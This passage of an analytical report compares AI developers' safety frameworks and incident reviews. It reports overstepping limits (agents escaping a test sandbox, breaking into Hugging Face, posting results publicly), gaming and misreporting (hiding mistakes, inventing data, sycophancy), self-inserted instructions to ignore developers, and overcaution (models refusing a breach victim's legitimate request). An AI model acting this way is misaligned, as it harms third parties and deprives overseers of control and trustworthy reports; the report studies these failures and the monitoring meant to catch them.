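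The Trust has gained some power, since it can request reviews and approves the choice of reviewers. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board must consult the Trust before approving them but does not need its consent. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. The policy can still be changed while staff are deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, which the rule in the invented trigger was written to prevent.

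Anthropic identifies its decision owners by job title, which many resolutions do not do. But its policy names no deputy for the Responsible Scaling Officer and has no procedure for handling a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

### Promises that depend on competitors

The first version of the policy required a pause if protections were not ready, regardless of what other companies were doing. The current version requires delay in only two situations, both involving highly capable models.

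Anthropic commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make the same argument about its own risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does. A third commitment applies if one competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic then promises a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily a delay.

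Neither delay rule applies if even one careless rival is close behind, because Anthropic is then not safely in the lead and its competitors do not all have strong protections. Anthropic accepts this deliberately. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. The argument has force, but the rules lapse in the kind of race where a developer is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which counts as a resolution under the definitions used here.

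Developers keep unreleased models secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, but no default applies when it cannot tell.

### Which passages bind

The whole policy is voluntary, and Anthropic can amend any part of it. Within those limits, its passages have three different standings.

| Standing | Passages |
|---|---|
| Binding: Anthropic states that it will do these things | Publish Risk Reports every three to six months; follow the 30-day rule; obtain outside review when both conditions hold; maintain at least its current protections against chemical and biological misuse; delay in the two competitor situations; follow the procedure for changing the policy |
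| Goals: Anthropic will report whether it meets them | The targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap for security, alignment, safeguards and policy; outside review of Risk Reports as a general practice |
| Recommendations to the industry: Anthropic cannot commit to following them alone | Strong arguments that even state-backed attackers could not misuse or steal a model that automates research; controls that would stop even a developer's own chief executive from misusing it |

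The last row has the most demanding protections. If a model crosses the automated research threshold, the policy calls for security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but only as a recommendation for all developers. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development work and search them with AI, and systematically test its models for signs of misalignment.

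The roadmap's goals deserve some credit because a public target with a published result is easier to check than a private intention, even if missing it has no set consequence. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments" and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had met two of them, launching the security projects and producing an internal report on data retention.

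### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help |
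| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

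OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, and at the Critical level it must also have them during development. It had not yet worked out the Critical safeguards, so all three Critical entries require it to "halt further development" until it has specified them. This is the strongest action in any of the three frameworks, and unlike Anthropic's delays, it does not depend on competitors.

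OpenAI decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, objects that the framework doesn't state a level of assurance and so "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI lists possible measurements, such as how long its staff take to fix a newly found way around the safeguards, but only as illustrations and without a passing score. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, announced the first model to reach that level, in cybersecurity.

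OpenAI and Anthropic also set different thresholds for automated research. One of OpenAI's two tests is whether a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic looks for a doubling of its fastest earlier pace. The same acceleration could therefore meet one company's threshold but not the other's.

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Unlike the members of a clinical trial's monitoring committee, these advisers work for the executive whose launch they may want to stop. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints them for one-year terms and can reject their advice or decide without it, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it. The board may reverse a decision.

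OpenAI also has a marginal-risk clause. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's equivalent clause requires more signatures, while OpenAI's sets a minimum level of protection.

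Version 2 also lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continuous attempts to break the safeguards. These attempts test the technology, but not whether an alert would reach the chief executive's deputy at a weekend.

### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels for weapons and for AI research and misalignment. These mark significant risks at a lower level of ability.

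For each critical level, Google sets an alert threshold low enough that a model should cross it before reaching the level itself. Once a model crosses the threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually means adding protections. If they judge that the risks are acceptable and that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may instead be to move the threshold. This is reasonable when the threshold was set too low, but a company that can move a threshold after a model crosses it could also do so just to avoid an inconvenient response.

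Google's tests for acceptable risk are also flexible. Before it releases a model that could help attackers, it must judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and it may consider that similar models elsewhere have few safeguards. It recommends a security level for the model's weights but can accept a lower one that matches what other developers apply. Safeguards on a model's use are never a condition for developing it further. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

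ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in its summary *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* that a designated internal body must approve a safety case before any broad release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels but calls the governance section thin, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

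### Four rules compared

The next table scores one rule from each framework, plus an incident-disclosure rule that OpenAI introduced in September 2026. "Yes" means an outsider with the company's records could check that part of the rule. "Partly" means the part rests largely on the company's judgement or covers only some cases.

| Part | Anthropic: outside review | OpenAI: halt at Critical | Google: alert threshold | OpenAI: incident disclosure |
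|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Yes: the model's research ability and the cuts in the report | Yes: capability tests | Partly: tests, expert opinion and other information | Yes: an employee flags a suspected case |
| Threshold | Partly: has numbers, but staff must estimate the quantities | Partly: mostly descriptions, with a final overall judgement | Partly: Google sets it and can adjust it | Partly: reviewers' judgement, leaning towards disclosure |
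| Action | Yes: obtain a review | Yes: halt development | Partly: assess the model and write a plan | Yes: publish a report |
| Time limit | Yes: one week to send the report | No | No | Partly: 6 or 12 business days, but longer for complex cases |
| Decision owner | Partly: four parties can declare heavy redaction, but no post is assigned the capability finding | Yes: chief executive or designee | Partly: an internal body approves broad releases | Partly: safety and alignment teams, with appeal to senior leaders |
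| Default action | No | Partly: once begun, the halt lasts until OpenAI sets a standard | No | None reported |
| Rule for changing the trigger | Yes: board approval after consulting the Trust | Yes: chief executive or designee, on the group's advice | Partly: the response plan may move the threshold | None reported |

The frameworks are weakest on default actions. They partly make up for this by requiring approval before a release, so an unapproved model stays unreleased and the developer bears the burden of the delay. This works for new products, but a model already on sale or in internal use keeps running while a question about it is undecided.

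The fixed deadlines in Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules are also nearly all for documents: 30 days for a risk analysis, a week to send a report, six business days for a disclosure. Neither company has set itself a deadline for restricting a model after a threshold is crossed. A publication deadline is still useful because it brings outsiders in while they can influence the next decision, but it is no substitute for the four-hour limit in the coding assistant's trigger.

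### Where incidents appear

The capability thresholds in all three frameworks concern what a model can do or, in some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests for automated research, how far AI progress has already accelerated. None has a safety incident as its condition. Incidents do appear elsewhere, mostly as reasons to investigate, report or think again:

- Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected.
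- Google counts the history and severity of related events among the factors in judging whether a risk is acceptable, and says it tries to learn from incidents.
- Anthropic must promptly investigate reports that someone has broken its policy, and notify the board of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

Anthropic's first policy promised a post-mortem and a policy update if a model passed a safety level unnoticed. Version 3.4 contains no such clause.

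OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written mainly to explain how the company meets new laws, covers incidents at more length. Under its response plan, staff assess an incident's severity, contain it, find the root cause and work on longer-term solutions. A serious incident can also oblige the company, under European rules, to reassess a model's risks and update its published report. The retrospective matters most for learning but is the least definite step. After an investigation, OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to record lessons and deal with open tasks. Google's engineers, by comparison, must write a postmortem whenever an outage passes a set size.

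The disclosure rule in the table's last column does start from incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment, which safety staff then place on one of three tracks. Cases ready for disclosure become public within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, typically involving other companies, take longer. An employee who is overruled on whether to disclose can appeal to senior leadership.

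This is the closest any of these companies has come to a trigger based on incidents, and it should produce a public record that other developers can use. But whoever chooses the track also chooses the deadline, so they can give an awkward case more time by calling it a "larger investigation". The only required action is to publish, so OpenAI could disclose the same failure three times on schedule and no rule would oblige anyone to change the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, goes further in its aims. The company thinks developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. At that date, OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

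### Grades and practice

In 2024, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a rubric that grades safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, including how credible a framework is and how much outside scrutiny it allows. In 2025, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A developer that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 52%. The frameworks commonly lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk and thresholds for pausing development.

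Those scores predate Anthropic's rewrite and Google's latest version, and they depend on which practices the graders chose to count. They are still useful evidence that the gaps in the table above are not limited to four hand-picked rules. However, the grades measure only what developers have written, so a company could score well with a framework that its staff ignore.

Outsiders can find it hard to establish even basic facts about who does the work. OpenAI's governance framework lists a Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it, but its text can't settle a dispute over whether the preparedness team still exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

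Anthropic has reported in more detail on where its practice fell short of its policy. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. Some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the promised sixfold safety margin. Anyone relying on the 2023 text would have believed that the margin was in place. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

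The lapses became public because Anthropic chose to report them, but it could identify them only because its old rules were exact. If the rules had required it to test its models "regularly", a three-day delay would not have broken them.

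## What AI developers' own incident reviews changed

Anthropic's 2024 disclosure was about breaches of its own rules. Developers have also published reviews of incidents in which a model misbehaved, and these usually end with a list of changes the company has made or promises to make. The items can be triggers, resolutions or one-off fixes, such as restoring an old version or adding a test.

OpenAI has published several unusually detailed reviews of its own incidents, each covering one failure. They show what kind of rule a developer writes soon after a failure, but not how often such rules prevent the next one, because nobody knows what would have happened without the rules.

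### A flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's review from a week later, traces the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes the adjustments together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

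Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and launched. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see the problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

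Restoring the old version and adding sycophancy tests to the launch process were one-off fixes, while the promise to value hands-on testing more is a resolution. OpenAI's main commitment falls between the two. The company will treat behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, and will do so on qualitative evidence even if user trials look good. This commitment specifies a signal and an action, but not a threshold or who decides. OpenAI could therefore launch an update that two of ten testers disliked and still argue that it had kept the commitment.

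OpenAI promised to explain the known limitations whenever it announces an incremental update. This small promise is the easiest to check, because anyone can compare it with the announcements, but a list of limitations would not have stopped this launch.

The testers' unease probably looks more telling now than it did in April. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since the previous May, and it does not report how often testers were uneasy about the ones that turned out fine. If they often were, their unease was weak evidence, and a rule that blocked every launch they were uneasy about would raise many false alarms. But holding back a change of tone does a company little harm, so it could tolerate quite a few false alarms.

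The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first account of the episode thin, compared the review to "a good outage postmortem". The comparison fits the review's explanation of causes better than its list of changes, since in a postmortem Google would have given each change an owner and a priority.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model often looked for ways around restrictions, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. Staff once told it to post some results only to the chat service Slack, but it spent an hour getting past its restrictions and then posted the results on a public website.

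OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it. Staff turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. They also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something the user would not have approved. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

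The new tests and extra training are one-off fixes. The monitor applies a trigger with a useful default action, since the session stays paused until the user decides whether to continue. The user is a weaker choice of decision owner, because they want the task finished and may have waited days for it. Research on escalation of commitment suggests that people in that position find it hard to stop.

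OpenAI has not described a rule that required the pause. It does not say when the pause happened or who ordered it. The company tested the new safeguards and concluded that it could restore access, but it does not state a standard that the safeguards had to meet. The pause was probably the right decision, but it does not oblige the team in charge of the next model to do the same, or even to tell anyone what it has seen.

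### Fifty-four days at OpenAI

On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators found evidence that OpenAI's agents were behind a break-in at another company. During internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models had escaped the environment meant to isolate them, coordinated with one another without permission, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the incident, and a 38-page technical report from OpenAI gives the details.

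The alarm that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on 19 July, but staff had seen signs of trouble since late May.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of internet access that the rules did not allow | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
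| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Staff learned that Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in | They contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
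| 20 July | Investigators linked their own agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face, blocked the test entirely and went public the next day |

Someone at OpenAI had a sign of trouble 46 days before agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and responders had a confirmed sign 14 days before the break-in.

The response on 5 July dealt with the flaws that responders had found, and rebuilding the service happened to delete the message board. The leaders in charge did not know that the board existed or understand the agents' messages, although other responders had identified the board eight days earlier. They let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

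OpenAI's incident response plan did not prevent any of this. OpenAI had published the plan in its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, two days after agents first got onto the internet through the internal service.

OpenAI also looked for the causes of the models' behaviour. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up on a task, however hopeless it looked, and training had sometimes rewarded them for getting round obstacles. OpenAI had also run the tests without many of the protections it uses in its products. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold.

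### Should they have acted sooner?

OpenAI writes in the summary post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but the same sentence in the technical report has "could". Both mention the benefit of hindsight. As in the studies of outcome bias, a fair judgment of the decisions depends on what people knew when they made them.

The agents' internet access in late May was a real warning signal. It broke a restriction, which was clear even without knowing about Hugging Face, but its seriousness was harder to judge. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a constant problem and has repaired the vast majority of the cases it has found. A team that sees such behaviour every week could reasonably have taken this for another case. It should at least have told whoever was responsible for the network, which would have taken only an email. OpenAI does not report whether it did.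 Stopping a training run on this evidence would have been a much bigger step, so it seems fairer to say that the team could have done so than that it should have.

The case against the decision on 27 June is much stronger. The responders had looked beyond the first alert and found agents using the message board and using an internal service as a route to other parts of the network, neither of which was part of the test. The on-call staff did have some reason to discount hostile-looking traffic, because the test was meant to show how well models could attack software, and such traffic might simply have meant that the test was working.

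OpenAI had probably also paused its long-running model by then because it had worked around restrictions. Its July account doesn't date the pause, but says access had been restored several weeks earlier. So at least one group in the company already saw such behaviour as a reason to stop, which justifies the word "should".

The mistake on 5 July was restarting the test. The leaders knew they had just cleaned up a serious compromise, but they hadn't received the findings of 27 June, which the company already had. If a rule had barred anyone from restarting a test before reading every recent alert about it, the leaders would have had both pieces of information. Such a rule would have required no special insight into how AI agents behave.

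OpenAI's diagnosis emphasizes detection more. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but investigators had the incident in mind when they improved the monitors they used for their retrospective reviews, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary days. The monitoring could therefore have the same weakness as the invented rule about forum posts. Better detection would not have been enough anyway, because the alert on 27 June arrived two weeks before the breach and the responders understood much of what they saw.

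### The 30-minute pause

After the breach, OpenAI adopted two rules that count as triggers. The first requires it to monitor any reinforcement learning run or evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, uses tools. For models in the more capable Astra class, the rule requires monitoring of all tool use.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors check the model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that take more resources to run. These investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the order of events for behavior such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

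Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the model runs it covers, though the figure varies a great deal between workloads. This is a substantial addition, so following the rule takes real commitment, but it also gives the company a continuing reason to narrow the rule later.

The threshold closely fits the last incident. The model mainly responsible for the breach was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rule should cover another model like it, but a somewhat weaker model with the same tendencies could fall outside it. The signal may also weaken as models improve. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of Astra found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour. Monitoring actions as well as reasoning should make up for some of this loss.

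OpenAI's second rule applies when monitoring finds something serious. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the alert is of the most severe kind, the recipients have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

| Part | In the 30-minute rule |
|---|---|
| Signal | An alert from the automated monitoring |
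| Threshold | A likely violation of a critical security boundary, for example |
| Action | Pause the activity |
| Time limit | 30 minutes after the responders receive the alert |
| Decision owner | The safety, security and research teams together |
| Default action | Pause if the teams are still unsure; OpenAI is still building automatic shutdown for cases in which nobody answers |
| Rule for changing the trigger | None published |

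This rule is the closest any published review comes to the invented trigger for the coding assistant. Its best feature is that responders must pause unless they can show that nothing dangerous is happening, so the pause does not have to wait for proof of danger, which can take days. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so under this rule they could not have dismissed the alert as false.

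The time limit also looks short enough for an incident of this kind. Agents took just under 13 hours to go from their first commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert.

The rule's main weaknesses concern who decides to pause and which alerts count. Three teams share the decision, so each can wait for another, and "expected to pause" is weaker than "must pause". The rule also applies only to alerts from the new monitoring. In late May the signal came from staff who noticed something odd, and on 27 June it came from a security tool. OpenAI hopes its monitors would now catch both incidents, but under the rule as published, an employee who notices something the monitors miss cannot start the 30-minute clock.

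If false alarms are frequent, researchers will want the monitoring system to classify fewer alerts as severe, because pauses delay their work and can waste expensive computing time. That may be the right correction, but it could also disable the trigger without any change to its written terms. OpenAI has not published who may change the severity settings.

### Who may stop or restart a run

The last part of OpenAI's action plan in the technical report covers incident response. It lists four "changes made", but OpenAI describes all of them as work still to do. The company will set triggers for escalation according to severity, establish how staff pass on concerns, specify which teams must take part, and clarify who has the authority to make decisions such as pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, and approving their return to service.

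The report partly covers how to stop an experiment, since responders who receive a severe alert can end it. OpenAI does not say who may approve a restart, which is a serious gap because agents reached Hugging Face four days after one. For now, OpenAI clears each workload separately, subject to conditions such as monitoring, restricted network access and review.

The plan has no deadline and no named person responsible for any of this, so it is only an intention to write triggers. The main changes after the breach were mixed.

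| Kind of change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Compulsory monitoring above a stated capability; the 30-minute pause |
| One-off fix | Removing the service that agents had exploited from the test environment; locking away the weights of the main model involved |
| Resolution | Rules for escalation and restarts; severity thresholds for stepping in during training |

Some of the one-off fixes deserve more credit than that label suggests. Removing the service that agents had exploited would rank as a strong fix on the hierarchy hospitals use to grade fixes. OpenAI also made large sacrifices, including pausing some training for two weeks. Its review covers the engineering well but is much less complete on the human decisions that allowed the tests to continue.

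OpenAI plans to set thresholds for training that distinguish between misbehaviour that calls for immediate containment, misbehaviour that staff should correct during the run, and misbehaviour that can wait until the next run. This scale is sensible and would have helped the team that saw the first signs in May, but OpenAI has not published the level at which each response begins.

### Disclosure after the wiki incident

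OpenAI introduced the disclosure rule described above after outsiders uncovered an incident that it had not made public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers published their report on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this. It promised a reporting framework within weeks and published one on 16 September.

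The framework sets deadlines of six or 12 business days for the simpler cases. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating. Security and legal obligations can delay the details. When the significance of an incident is uncertain, the framework favours publishing.

OpenAI argued that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* qualifies this by noting that the company had already signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code gives a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI's rule still fills a gap, because reports under the code go to regulators, not the public, and a forgotten wiki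 full of agents' messages fits neither category well.

One advantage of the European deadlines is that they run from when the provider becomes aware of the problem. OpenAI's six-day deadline applies to cases that somebody has already judged ready for disclosure. If it starts only with that judgement, the company can decide slowly without breaking the rule.

OpenAI published six cases along with the framework:

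- An unreleased model in the Astra family added instructions to its own summaries of earlier work, including instructions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model looked for leaked credentials online, then made up earnings figures when it could not get the real ones.
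- Models uploaded material to public websites without asking the user, once in October and once in January.
- Models in separate training exercises used an internal service to exchange requests and answers.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public websites, although their instructions allowed only local files.

The last four cases resemble the Hugging Face incident but are milder: the models tried to access outside resources or used channels that nobody had given them. OpenAI could base a trigger on the whole group rather than on the breach alone.

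The dates are harder to reconcile. Fried and Sabin place the earliest incident in October, while OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* refers to behaviour the company had observed in the last six months, or since about mid-March. Both can be right if staff discovered the older cases long after they happened. The October upload would then have gone unnoticed for more than four months, and a publication deadline does not shorten delays in discovery.

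### What the companies leave out

A developer that reviews its own incidents also chooses which ones the public hears about. The summary post of 26 August presents the Hugging Face breach as a warning to the world but does not mention the wiki incident, which outsiders reported nine days later. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered such events. OpenAI was therefore free to decide whether to publish.

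The alert of 27 June is also missing from the summary post and its timeline, and appears only in the technical report. Reporters quickly found it there, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* shows. Anyone who read only the summary would learn that one team had noticed something in May and that the leaders in July had not heard about it, but not that responders had investigated the activity in between and let it continue.

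Neither document explains why. OpenAI quotes the agents' reasoning at length, including their doubts about whether they had permission. It gives no comparable account of the on-call staff's reasoning, though they presumably remember it. A facilitator trained in Etsy's method would have begun by asking what the responders could see and how they concluded that the test could go on. OpenAI could publish the answers without naming anyone. The company says it is still reviewing its response to alignment incidents, so it may still publish some of this. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research could not provide this account for May, because Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers only 26 June to 13 July.

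Legal risk may partly explain the reticence. In the week of the review, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the breach, according to Axios, and other states had asked the company to preserve documents. A lawyer would certainly prefer that the company write "could have" rather than "should have". A company that fears a lawsuit has much the same reason to withhold details as an engineer who fears punishment.

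Developers are difficult to compare for now, because ranking them by the failures they describe would penalise those that describe them fully. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said, since the breach, that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. OpenAI's review makes the company look worse than saying nothing would have, but it includes enough dates and decisions for outsiders to find fault with it.

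Published reviews also state promises without reporting whether they were kept. On 24 July an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company would publish a technical report on the breach, but gave no date. OpenAI published the report about a month later, so a developer can keep even an undated promise when journalists and rival executives are asking for the result. OpenAI has not set a date for reporting whether it has finished the rules on escalation and restarts, or how often its responders have met the 30-minute limit.

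## What happened when AI capability thresholds were reached

OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule after its models had broken into another company's systems. Capability thresholds should take effect before a model has harmed anyone. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the protections for one of its thresholds to a new model. In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide what to do about a model that might have reached the highest level in its framework. Neither company was sure at first that its model had reached the threshold.

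### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

A model reached Anthropic's threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By Anthropic's account, its policy at the time required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if a model had reached this threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

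Anthropic began preparing one model earlier. It had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below the threshold, but had seen some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to have the protections ready for its next most advanced model, whether or not that model needed them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes two kinds of test. If a model does badly on a rule-out test, the company can be confident that the model is below the threshold. A rule-in test aims to show that a model has crossed the threshold, and is much harder to run because it usually involves trials with people. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while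 the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The table shows the results of this trial and three other tests.

| Test | Anthropic's lines | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: score compared with people who lacked Claude | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First virology task | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
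| Second virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered at least as well as experts | More than 80%, or 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 passed the rule-in line on one test and was well short of the line on another. In the planning trial, people without Claude scored 25% on average and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio of about 2.5. That was acceptable by Anthropic's own figures, but the company considered it too close to 2.8 to rule the threshold out. This was sensible with such small groups, since the ratio would have been 2.9 if the group without Claude had scored 22%.

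Sonnet 4 kept the older ASL-2 protections, although both of its virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule called for more evaluation. Its planning trial had also used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. The test results alone did not distinguish Sonnet 4 from Opus 4, and Anthropic also relied on outside biosecurity specialists. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the path to a weapon, but that Sonnet 4 made too little change to matter.

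At Anthropic, one team wrote up the test results for Opus 4, a second team criticised the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the final decision. On 22 May 2025, the company announced that it was releasing the model under ASL-3. This was a precautionary activation, meaning that Anthropic applied the protections for a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

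The protections included filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, at first only for help with biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the weights, which are a very large file. Anthropic described the extra computation as moderate and expected the filters to block some legitimate requests.

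However, eight days before the announcement, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the change excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic also said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests cleared the model, but it set no deadline for deciding. This matters less than it would in most rules, because the protections stay in place until Anthropic decides.

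### Acting before the answer is known

If a rule applies only once a model has crossed a threshold, the company can carry on as before until someone proves the danger. Anthropic found that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches the threshold, which is when proof is most urgent. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the company must act unless it can show that the model is safe, so a slow or inconclusive test no longer allows it to delay.

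The negligence rule from Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment shows why such early action can be worthwhile. Suppose protections cost $20 million, and a model past the threshold would do an expected $1 billion of damage without them. The protections are then worth their cost if there is more than a 2% chance that the model has crossed, which is far short of proof.

But if a company acted whenever the chance was 2%, 49 of every 50 activations would be false alarms. It would probably never learn which ones, because a model that causes no harm with protections in place looks the same whether or not it needed them.

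Refusals meant to stop attackers also hold up legitimate users, including victims of attacks. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to deal with the July 2026 break-in, the models refused to help, and Hugging Face turned to an open-source Chinese model.

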